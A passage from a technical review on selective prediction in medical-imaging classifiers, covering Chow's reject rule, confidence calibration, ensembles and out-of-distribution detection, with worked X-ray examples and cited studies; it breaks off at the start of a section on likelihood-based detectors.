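# Withholding AI outputs outside a model's competence: calibrated confidence, out-of-distribution detection and explanations

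## What it means for a model to withhold an output

Selective prediction is the practice of showing a machine-learning model's output on some cases and withholding it on others. The idea dates from work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. Much of the testing since then has used medical images, where a wrong output can leave a patient untreated or lead to treatment they do not need.

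To withhold an output, also called "abstaining" or "rejecting", is to give no prediction on a case. The gate is the rule that decides, case by case, whether the user sees the output. In a hospital, the gate usually also defers, which means it passes the case to a named person, most often a doctor, because somebody still has to read the scan. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares abstaining to the choice of a general practitioner faced with unusual symptoms, who can risk a diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money.

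### Why a classifier always answers

Most of the models in question are classifiers. In the simplest design, a classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list and predicts the label with the highest one. A network whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" will label a picture of a bicycle as one of the two, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the premise behind this design the closed-set assumption, under which training and testing both proceed as if no other classes existed.

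That assumption often fails in hospitals. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained a model on chest X-rays that showed either no disease or some of three common ones, after removing every image with any of six other diseases, including collapsed lung. They then tested it on 500 studies in which any of the nine diseases could appear. Models trained this way tended to label the unfamiliar diseases "no disease". If a familiar disease was also present, the X-ray was still labelled abnormal, so the problem was mainly with patients who had only an unfamiliar one. Performance across the whole test set fell by only about 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a "no disease" label is dangerous for a patient with a collapsed lung.

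A change of equipment can alter how often a model flags a scan. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on the scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system flagged 6.3% of women for recall, meaning further tests, when the images came from an older Hologic machine, and 10.9% when they came from a newer Hologic model. A recall is not necessarily an error, but Kelly and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data.

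### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a gate should withhold an output comes from C. K. Chow, who proposed it in 1957 and worked out its consequences in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong output, 0 to a correct output, and d, a value between 0 and 1, to a withheld output. If the model's top label has probability p of being right, showing it incurs an average penalty of 1 − p, while withholding it always incurs d. The gate should therefore withhold whenever the probability of being wrong, 1 − p, is greater than d.

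With d at 0.2, the gate shows only predictions whose probability is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, in the two-label case, the rule depends only on whether the probability exceeds the threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the gate withholds nothing when d is 0.5 or more.

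*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes a model that classifies a cell in a bone marrow smear, assigning a probability of 52% to "plasma cell" and 48% to "precursor B-cell". Ordinary software reports only "plasma cell", although doctors use the plasma cell count to help decide whether the patient has multiple myeloma and should start chemotherapy. Under Chow's rule, the chance of error is 0.48, so the gate withholds the output unless withholding is treated as nearly half as bad as an error.

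Setting d is difficult because someone has to weigh a missed tumour against ten minutes of a radiologist's time, and the two have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, examine two ways around this. A hospital can fix the highest error rate it will tolerate among the outputs it shows and then show as many as possible, or it can fix the share of cases on which it wants an output and make the error rate on those as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both of these, and Chow's version, which sets d explicitly, lead to the same kind of gate. It works out the expected error on each case, shows outputs below a cut-off and withholds those above it (cases exactly on the cut-off may need to be decided at random). People who disagree about where to set the cut-off can therefore still agree on how to build the gate.

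All of this assumes that the probabilities are true. Chow showed that if they are, the error rate follows directly from the reject function, which gives how many cases the gate withholds at each threshold. A hospital could then calculate its error rate without checking any diagnoses. But a real model only estimates these probabilities, and its estimates are least reliable on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

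### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

The bone marrow cell is ambiguous because plasma cells shade gradually from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists disagree about the ones in the middle. Ambiguity rejection means withholding an output on such cases, which lie close to the boundary between two labels. Novelty rejection means withholding an output because the input falls where there was little or no training data. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) cites a healthcare model that used novelty rejection to withhold predictions for patients younger than those in the training set.

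Ruggieri and Pugnana tie ambiguity to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the case itself, and novelty to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of data. The type of uncertainty affects what to do next. More training images will not settle a cell that is truly borderline, though another laboratory test might. If the images are unfamiliar because they come from a new scanner, training the model on more images from that scanner may well solve the problem.

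A single confidence score does not reliably cover both kinds of uncertainty, because an unfamiliar input only sometimes produces a low score. Valdenegro-Toro shows that a network trained on handwritten digits assigns some pictures of clothing, such as a shirt or a shoe, to one of the ten digits with very low uncertainty. Chow's rule would let those outputs through, so many gates also check how closely the input resembles the training data. The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in measurements than in theory, though. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested scores meant to detect one kind or the other, and could not tell the two kinds apart from how the scores performed.

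"Unfamiliar" covers several situations:

- In a covariate shift the inputs look different but the possible labels are the same. Blurred images, a new scanner and an unseen subtype of a known disease all belong here.
- In a new-class shift the right answer is not on the list. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier for apes and bears: a meerkat is a near miss, a photograph of a house number a far one.
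- In a label shift each disease looks as it did before, but some have become more or less common.
- In a concept shift the meaning of a label changes, for instance because doctors redraw the definition of a disease.

Definitions of "covariate shift" vary. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) limits the term to cases where the same input still implies the same diagnosis, such as an older group of patients, and classifies different imaging equipment separately. Jaeger and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include a new scanner. Their usage is more useful for thinking about gates because it separates inputs the model could still get right from inputs it cannot.

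### Predictions without a good explanation

A prediction can pass both the confidence check and the out-of-distribution check and still deserve suspicion. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of the image. A model trained on that hospital's images may learn to rely on the mark instead of the lungs. The next image from the hospital looks familiar, the predicted probability is high, and the answer may be correct. But if a healthy patient needs the portable machine, the model may classify that patient as sick.

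Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues start from shortcuts of this kind in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) and argue that a gate should also withhold a prediction that lacks a satisfactory explanation. An explanation can fail because it does not reflect how the model reached its output or because the reader finds it implausible. Either failure can occur without low confidence or an unusual input, which is the argument for treating a failed explanation as a third reason to withhold.

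Explanations take several forms. A feature attribution estimates how much each input feature or pixel contributed to the prediction. For a refused loan, it might give most of the weight to a low income, while for an image it is shown as a coloured overlay called a saliency map. An explanation by similar examples shows training cases that resemble the new one. A concept explanation names the findings that led to the output in terms a doctor would use, such as an enlarged heart. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction.

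Gitau cautions that knowing which parts of an input a model uses is different from knowing how much to trust its answer. A sensible-looking saliency map does not correct a probability that is too high, so an explanation check has to work alongside calibrated confidence and out-of-distribution detection.

### The basic measures

Every gate described so far computes a score for the case, compares it with a threshold, and shows the output if the score is high enough. A confidence score is any number that can rank predictions from most to least trustworthy for this purpose, and it need not be a probability.

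Coverage is the share of all cases on which the user sees an output. A silent failure is a wrong output that passes the gate. There are two ways to turn silent failures into a rate, and they differ only in what goes underneath:

- selective risk = wrong outputs shown ÷ all outputs shown
- generalized risk = wrong outputs shown ÷ all cases, including the withheld ones

Generalized risk is therefore selective risk multiplied by coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) explain when each measure is useful in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know the selective risk, which is the chance that the output is wrong. Someone judging the whole system before knowing which cases it will accept wants the generalized risk, which is the chance that a case will end in a silent failure, meaning a wrong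 output that isn't withheld.

Both depend on where the threshold sits. The failure-detection AUROC does not. It is the probability that a correct prediction, picked at random, has a higher score than a wrong one picked at random, so 0.5 means the score is useless for telling them apart and 1 means it separates them perfectly. It says nothing about how often the model is wrong in the first place. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this can reward the wrong thing: if a change in training makes the model commit extra errors that are easy to spot, the AUROC goes up while the model gets worse. (Other measures average the risk over all thresholds, to take in both the model and the score.)

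### A worked example

In an invented example, a model reads 1,000 chest X-rays. Of these, 900 come from scanners that the training data covered well, and the model gets 45 of them (5%) wrong. The other 100 come from a new scanner, and the model gets 30 of them wrong. Without a gate to withhold outputs, the radiologist sees 75 errors in 1,000 outputs.

If a confidence gate withholds the 200 cases with the lowest scores, it catches 45 of the 75 errors. If an out-of-distribution (OOD) gate then withholds, from the remaining 800, the 60 images that look least like the training data, it catches 12 more.

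| | Outputs shown | Errors shown | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | 75 | 100% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Confidence gate | 800 | 30 | 80% | 3.75% | 3.0% |
| Confidence gate, then OOD gate | 740 | 18 | 74% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Withholding 200 cases at random would have produced some of that improvement. It would remove about 15 errors and lower generalized risk to 6.0%, because fewer outputs would be released. Selective risk would stay at 7.5%, because random withholding doesn't favor wrong outputs over correct ones. The confidence gate in the example catches three times as many errors as random withholding, and only the additional errors caught are due to its use of confidence.

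It withholds 60% of the errors, but also 17% of the correct predictions (155 outputs). A stricter or looser threshold would give a different pair of percentages, and the AUROC summarizes these pairs across all thresholds.

The OOD gate withholds 48 correct outputs to catch 12 errors. This doesn't mean the gate is badly built. The model was right on 70 of the 100 images from the new scanner, so even a perfect detector of new scanners would have withheld those 70 correct outputs. Jaeger and colleagues raise the same problem with research on OOD detection, which usually tests whether a method spots outliers without checking whether the classifier got them wrong.

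Under Chow's costs, the second gate is worth adding only if a withheld case costs less than a fifth of an error, because the gate withholds 60 cases to prevent 12 errors. The confidence gate withholds 200 cases to prevent 45 errors, so its break-even point is slightly higher, at 0.225. Whether the gates help therefore depends on d, the cost of a radiologist's attention to a withheld case relative to the cost of an error. If d is 0.1, the total cost falls from 75 with no gate to 50 with the confidence gate and 44 with both. If d is 0.3, the total rises from 75 to 90 and then to 96, and the hospital would have done better with neither gate.

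The example assumes several things that a real hospital would have to check, including that the confidence scores are right. If the gate had ranked the cases badly, it could have withheld a different 200 X-rays and caught 15 errors instead of 45, and nobody looking only at the coverage would have noticed.

Developers must also choose a threshold for withholding outputs, and they may have to change it later. Kelly and colleagues had to reset their threshold for recalling women when they moved a mammography system from old scans to a live trial in London, where it ran in the background without affecting care. They had used data from 2016 to set the threshold. In 2023, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked the scans as well as before, with an AUROC for cancer of 0.98 in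 both periods. A threshold for withholding outputs relies on the same kind of score, so it can become outdated in the same way.

The benefit of withholding an output also depends on the accuracy of the person who takes over. In the example, the two gates send 260 X-rays to a radiologist, and the model would have got 57 of them wrong. Many of these X-rays are hard for anyone to read, and if the radiologist gets more than 57 of the 260 (22%) wrong, withholding the model's outputs has increased the number of errors.

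## Confidence scores and their calibration

Most classifiers produce a confidence score as a by-product of choosing a label. A gate can use that score as it is, or developers can calibrate it first, so that about 90% of predictions with a 90% score are correct. Calibration makes the score more accurate but often doesn't change which outputs the gate withholds.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each label, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

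pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit for label i, and k is the number of labels. Suppose a model sorts chest X-rays into "normal", "pneumonia" and "tuberculosis", and the logits for one image are 2, 1 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which gives probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%. The model predicts "normal", and the usual confidence score is that label's probability, 66%, known as the maximum softmax probability.

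A network's softmax probabilities add up to 1, but they don't necessarily match how often the network is right. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that modern networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their probabilities are higher than their accuracy. One reason is that training can keep pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 after it has stopped improving the choice of label.

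Entropy is an alternative score that uses all the probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has an equal share, so a gate withholds cases with high entropy. With three labels, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% give an entropy of 0.69, while 50%, 25% and 25% give 1.04. Both cases have a maximum probability of 50%, but a gate with an entropy threshold between those two values would withhold only the second. With only two labels, entropy and maximum probability always rank cases in the same order of confidence.

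### Scores from repeated predictions

One network's output can't show whether a slightly different network would have given another answer. An ensemble tests this with several networks of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. The average of their probabilities is the prediction, and the spread between those probabilities is a measure of uncertainty. The networks usually agree on images like those in the training data, because they were all trained on the same examples. Training constrains their predictions less on unfamiliar images, so they are more likely to disagree, although they sometimes still agree.

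A common measure of the spread is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks both give a nodule a 50% chance of being malignant, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If one network gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49. Mutual information is therefore high when the networks' predictions differ, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, and low when they are similar, even if they are all close to 50%.

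Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally disable it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image many times and measure how much the answers vary. Test-time augmentation changes the image instead of the network, for example by flipping, rotating or slightly brightening it. If a small change in brightness turns "benign" into "malignant", the original answer deserves little trust.

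These methods cost more computing than a single prediction, and the benefit isn't guaranteed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites many studies in which ensembles improved calibration, but also evidence that an ensemble isn't necessarily better calibrated than its members. (Language models can also state a confidence in words, but that is generated text and may not match the probabilities inside the model.)

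### Expected calibration error

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

Suppose the confidence scores of the 1,000 invented X-rays from the previous section fell into three bins:

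| Confidence | X-rays | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | 80 | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| 80–90% | 120 | 86% | 82.5% | 3.5 |
| 90–100% | 800 | 98.25% | 96.25% | 2 |

The ECE is 0.08 × 6 + 0.12 × 3.5 + 0.80 × 2 = 2.5 percentage points. The top bin contributes 1.6 of those points because it holds 80% of the cases. The bottom bin has the largest gap but contributes only 0.48 points because it holds 8% of the cases. Penso prefers adaptive ECE, which sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of cases.

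Scores can have a low ECE without being useful to a gate. If the model gave every X-ray a confidence of 92.5%, its ECE would be zero, since it is right 92.5% of the time. But the gate couldn't use these scores to separate the 75 errors from the 925 correct outputs.

### Temperature scaling

The most widely used correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying the softmax:

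pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)]

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. In the three-label example, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "normal" from 66% to 50%. The predicted label never changes, because the largest logit stays the largest after the division.

Developers choose T using labelled cases kept out of training, usually picking the value that gives their labels the highest overall probability. The result depends on those labels being right, but doctors often disagree about medical images, and some datasets take their labels from software that reads radiology reports, which adds more mistakes. Penso found that calibration is even more sensitive to wrong labels than training is.

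### Why calibration may not change what the gate withholds

With two labels, the confidence after temperature scaling depends only on T and on the gap g between the two logits:

confidence = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−g/T)]

A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence for an X-ray with a gap of 3 from 95% to 82%, and for one with a gap of 2 from 88% to 73%. Because the order stays the same, a gate that always withholds the least confident 20% of cases will withhold the same cases before and after scaling, and let the same errors through.

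Calibration does matter if the threshold is a probability, as it is under Chow's rule. A gate that withholds every answer below 80% would show the answers for both X-rays before scaling, when the model is overconfident, but only the first one afterwards. If d, the penalty for withholding, is 0.2 and the scaled probabilities are the true ones, the second answer has a 27% chance of being wrong and the gate should withhold it.

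With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four labels and three images:

| Image | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.3 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45%, 40%, 10%, 5% | 59% | 45% | 33% |
| B | 20%, 20%, 40%, 20% | 77% | 40% | 30% (29.6%) |
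| C | 30%, 38%, 26%, 6% | 58% | 38% | 30% (29.9%) |

At a temperature of 1, the model is most confident about image A. At 0.3 it is most confident about image B, because a low temperature magnifies the top label's lead over the second most likely label, and B's top label is twice as likely as any other. At 3 the unlikely labels matter more, and B has three other fairly plausible labels, so the model is least confident about B.

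The effect on real gates seems to be small. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared gates with a perfect one that shows every correct output before any wrong one. (On the invented X-rays, a perfect gate would let through no errors at 80% coverage, whereas the confidence gate let through 30.) They tested three networks on small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all three but barely changed their distance from the perfect gate. Ensembles of five networks came closest to the perfect gate, because averaging their outputs can reorder the cases.

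Some corrections can make a gate worse. Histogram binning gives every score in a bin the same value, so the gate can no longer rank the cases inside a bin and has to choose between them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it for this purpose. To test whether a score could be improved, they suggest training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model finds errors better than the confidence score does, the score is ranking cases badly.

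### Withholding unreliable probabilities

Sometimes a doctor needs the probability itself. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, "no cancer" is probably the correct prediction, but the 30% risk may change the patient's care. A standard confidence gate tends to withhold such a case because 30% is too far from certainty. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) propose a gate that would show the 30% if it is reliable and withhold probabilities that are likely to be wrong.

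Selective calibration requires a model's probabilities to be calibrated across the outputs that a gate doesn't withhold. If the model predicts cancer, for example, 30% of the patients with a displayed risk of 30% should develop it, and the same should hold at every other level of risk. Suppose a model's probabilities are correct for inputs that have a certain feature and too low by a fixed amount for inputs that lack it. The confidence score can't separate the two groups, because both contain every level of risk. A gate that withholds the outputs for all inputs without the feature leaves only correct probabilities.

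In practice nobody knows in advance which feature to look for, so Fisch and colleagues train a small second network, the selector, to find the unreliable cases. Its inputs include the original model's probabilities and several measures of how unusual the case is. The original model stays fixed. To prepare the selector for conditions that the training data doesn't contain, they simulate shifts:

1. They draw a batch of random alterations, such as changes of contrast or rotations, and apply each one to a whole set of training images.
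2. They run the original model on every altered set and measure the calibration error among the cases that the selector would show.
3. They pick the sets with the worst error and adjust the selector to reduce it, with a penalty that stops the selector from withholding everything.

After many rounds, the threshold is set to reach the desired coverage. Setting it requires new cases but no diagnoses, so a hospital could use its own unlabelled scans.

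The original lung cancer model predicted from a CT scan whether the patient would develop the disease within six years. Fisch and colleagues trained the selector on 6,282 scans from a screening trial at 33 hospitals, and simulated shifts by changing how much each hospital contributed. They tested it on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, where the patients and types of scan differed. Across this test and two on photographs, the method reduced calibration error among the shown cases by 18–25% compared with standard gates, averaged over levels of coverage.

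The lung cancer test also showed that an ordinary confidence gate can have a low error rate while giving no help with the patients who most need a prediction. Most of the outputs the gate showed were for patients with a predicted risk near zero, and a disproportionate share of the patients whose outputs it withheld went on to develop cancer. The new selector withheld relatively fewer outputs for patients who later developed cancer.

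The method depends on simulating the right kind of shift. Reweighting data from 33 hospitals can't imitate a scanner that none of them has, and Fisch and colleagues call their lung cancer simulation relatively weak. They also measured calibration across all patients whose predictions were shown, so the probabilities could still be wrong for a particular group. A later method, from *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024), trains the selector together with a correction to the probabilities. In tests that included medical diagnosis, it produced lower calibration error than a range of selection and recalibration methods.

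### Rare conditions in intensive care

An average over all patients can also hide how well a model performs for those who are ill. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. Their main model, MedFuse, combines a chest X-ray with measurements from the patient's record and gives a separate probability for each condition. They used entropy to decide which predictions to withhold.

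MedFuse's average expected calibration error (ECE) was only 2.08 percentage points, but the calibration error was 49.20 points among patients who had the condition in question and 8.86 points among those who didn't. Of the 25 categories, "other upper respiratory disease" had the lowest overall error, at 0.68 points, but the error among patients who had it was 92.06 points.

Calibration error measured only among ill patients can mislead, because it can be large even when a model's probabilities are right overall. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a condition and the model gives all 100 a risk of 10%. It predicts "no" for everyone with 90% confidence and is right for 90 of them, so its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it is wrong for all ten patients who have the condition, so the error in that group is 90 percentage points. This happens because the model can't tell who is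 ill. The result is still dangerous for a gate, since a confidence threshold of 85% would let all ten wrong answers through.

The gate performed badly. Without it, MedFuse had an average AUROC for diagnosis (the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher probability than one without it) of 0.739. This fell to 0.705 when Lechuga López and colleagues withheld uncertain predictions and averaged the results over many thresholds. The drop was larger, from 0.681 to 0.625, in a model that used only the patient's record, so combining two kinds of data doesn't explain it. The gate tended to do worse on conditions with a larger error among ill patients, and the same pattern appeared in two other models that combine X-rays and records. Part of the drop may come from the measure, which becomes unstable when the gate withholds so many predictions that few ill patients remain.

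Temperature scaling lowered MedFuse's ECE slightly, to 1.97, and left the gated AUROC at 0.705, as expected, since each condition is a two-label problem. Giving the rare positive cases more weight during training worked better on average, raising the gated AUROC to 0.764, although the overall ECE worsened to 4.88. The improvement varied a lot between conditions and was rarely statistically significant. All the data came from one intensive-care benchmark, so other hospitals might see a different pattern.

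### A calibrated ensemble on new thyroid images

The intensive-care study tested models on the kind of data they were trained on. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) also tested models on images from a different source. They trained ensembles of five networks to tell benign thyroid nodules from malignant ones, using 5,000 ultrasound images from the TN5000 dataset. They calibrated each network with vector scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but adjusts each label's logit separately.

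Their two-stage gate first sends an image to a radiologist if the mutual information is high, meaning that the five networks' predictions differ. Otherwise, the system recommends a needle biopsy when the probability of cancer is high, suggests no biopsy when it is low, and sends the image to the radiologist when it is in between.

This worked fairly well on TN5000. The system sent 31% of the images to a radiologist and suggested skipping biopsy for only 14 of the 3,574 malignant nodules. Calibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.029 to 0.014 but did not clearly change how well mutual information ranked the errors. It also reduced the share of images sent to a radiologist from 33% to 31%, which makes sense because the second stage uses probability thresholds.

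The maximum softmax probability, the simplest score, ranked errors best. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate among shown cases was 3.1% with this score and 4.5% with mutual information, probably because mutual information misses nodules for which all five networks give uncertain predictions. The choice of score mattered less in the full two-stage system, since the second stage catches many of those nodules.

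Sadib and colleagues then trained a final ensemble on TN5000, fixed its calibration and thresholds, and applied it to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K. With the gate at the same setting, the results were much worse:

| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nodules that were malignant | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| AUROC for malignancy | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
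| Biopsy recommendations where the nodule was malignant | 95% | 62% |

The gate sent twice as large a share of the unfamiliar images to a radiologist, but the recommendations it still showed were far less reliable than before. A stricter setting, which Sadib and colleagues had chosen for their main test on TN3K, sent 83.7% of the images to a radiologist. Even then, 22 of the 94 biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules.

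Part of the decline occurred because TN3K contains fewer malignant nodules. Even if the system made mistakes at the same rates as before, a larger share of its biopsy recommendations would be for benign nodules. That alone would lower the last figure in the table from 95% to about 83%. The further fall to 62% reflects worse performance on the new images. Nodules were also marked differently in the two datasets, which affected how the researchers cropped the images, and the study couldn't separate this effect from that of differences between the hospitals' equipment or patients.

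Sadib and colleagues recommend recalibrating the system and checking its thresholds at each new site, which normally requires confirmed diagnoses from that site. Penso proposes recalibrating without those diagnoses, by estimating the model's accuracy on the new images and adjusting its average confidence to match. Either approach could make a probability threshold meaningful again. But in a two-label problem like this one, a new temperature would leave a single network's ranking of the nodules unchanged, including any wrong answers near the top.

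## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input by how unusual it is, and the system withholds the model's output if the score is too high. Developers normally build the detector from the training data alone, since they can't know which strange inputs will turn up later. They can still choose a threshold, such as one that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass.

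Researchers test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The detection AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. A detector can do well on this measure and badly on the failure-detection AUROC, which compares wrong predictions with correct ones. Another common measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones.

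### Near and far OOD

A far-OOD input has little in common with the training data, like a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye mixed in with retinal images. A near-OOD input closely resembles the training data, like a chest X-ray that shows a disease the model never learned. Researchers often class a change of scanner as covariate shift instead.

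Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, sorted 14 medical datasets along these lines. One of their models uses a particular type of MRI scan to tell patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and they tested it with these inputs:

| Input | Category |
|---|---|
| The same type of MRI from a scanner left out of training | Covariate shift |
| A brain MRI that shows stroke damage or a tumour | Near-OOD |
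| A CT scan of a patient from the same study | Near-OOD |
| An MRI of the heart or abdomen | Far-OOD |

The CT scan is a borderline case. The patient still either has Alzheimer's or doesn't, but brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, so Gutbrod and colleagues expected the model's answers to be unreliable.

### Scores from the logits

The cheapest detector reuses the maximum softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the same logits but keeps their overall size, which the softmax discards:

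energy score = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0.1, the energy score is 2.4. If every logit were 5 lower, the softmax would still give the top label 66%, but the energy score would drop to −2.6. A gate that withholds low scores could therefore catch an image that gives only weak support to every label. (Some papers flip the sign, so that a high energy marks an unusual input.)

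Both scores fail when an unfamiliar input produces large logits. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a model to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar footage and 94% on footage of robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys. Across all their near-OOD tests, the average detection AUROC was 0.53 for maximum softmax probability and 0.49 for energy, about the same as guessing.

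The scores do better on ordinary photographs, though not well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on three sets of photographs from outside those categories. The average FPR@95 for maximum softmax probability was 66.5%, so about two thirds of the unfamiliar photographs passed as familiar. Familiar inputs can also get low confidence, for example when a photograph contains several objects and so has more than one reasonable label. The scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

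### Distances between features

Feature-based detectors use the numbers that a network computes just before the logits, called its features. To use the Mahalanobis distance, developers run the training images through the network, compute the average features μ for each class, and estimate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score for a new image x with features f(x) is its distance from the nearest class:

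D(x) = min over classes c of [f(x) − μ_c]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [f(x) − μ_c]

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less if the training images vary a lot in that direction. Suppose a network has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the class average on the first feature scores (2 ÷ 2)² = 1, while an image 2 units away on the second scores (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16.

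This formula works best if each class forms a single, roughly oval cloud of points. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image, so it doesn't need the classes to have that shape. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) set k to 50 and chose a threshold that 99% of the training images would pass.

On the near-OOD tests in OpenMIBOOD, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.79 and the nearest-neighbour score 0.72, both far better than the logit-based scores. Gutbrod and colleagues found that logit-based methods tended to do better on ImageNet, so results on everyday photographs are a poor guide for a hospital choosing a detector. Even with the Mahalanobis distance, about half of the near-OOD images would pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

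A version that combines Mahalanobis distances from every layer of the network reached 0.96, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. The method was nearly perfect on microscope images that differed in species, cell type, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. Early layers respond to edges and colours, so much of the method's success probably came from detecting changes in equipment.

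The Mahalanobis distance can also miss an obvious change. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify skin lesions in images without ink marks, then tested detectors on images with ink. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour already varies a lot in the features of familiar images, so Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to a change of colour. When they removed the most colour-sensitive directions from the features, the gap narrowed. The missed marks lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 9 percentage points for black ink and 20 for purple.

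Yang and colleagues identify another weakness, which affects models trained on a single kind of image. Every image in a chest X-ray dataset is a chest X-ray, so features that distinguish X-rays from other pictures don't help the model choose a label. They prove that a network that keeps only the information it needs to predict labels will discard such features completely. Real networks don't compress their inputs that far, but the effect can still be large. With models trained on medical images, 53% of handwritten digits passed at the 95% threshold.

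One remedy is to measure distances with a general-purpose network, trained on a wide variety of images and not adapted to the medical task. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced FPR@95 to 0.9% for images from a different domain, but only to 79.7% for unseen classes from the same domain. They therefore use the general-purpose network as a first filter, followed by a detector based on the medical model's own features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports similar figures for a Mahalanobis detector, 1.1% and 81.2%, and describes detection within a single domain as largely unsolved. For a chest X-ray model, a lung disease absent from the training data would therefore be much harder to detect than a knee X-ray.

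### Models of how likely an image is

A generative model learns the distribution of the training images without needing labels, and estimates p(x), the likelihood of a new image under that distribution. The gate then withholds outputs for images with a low likelihood.

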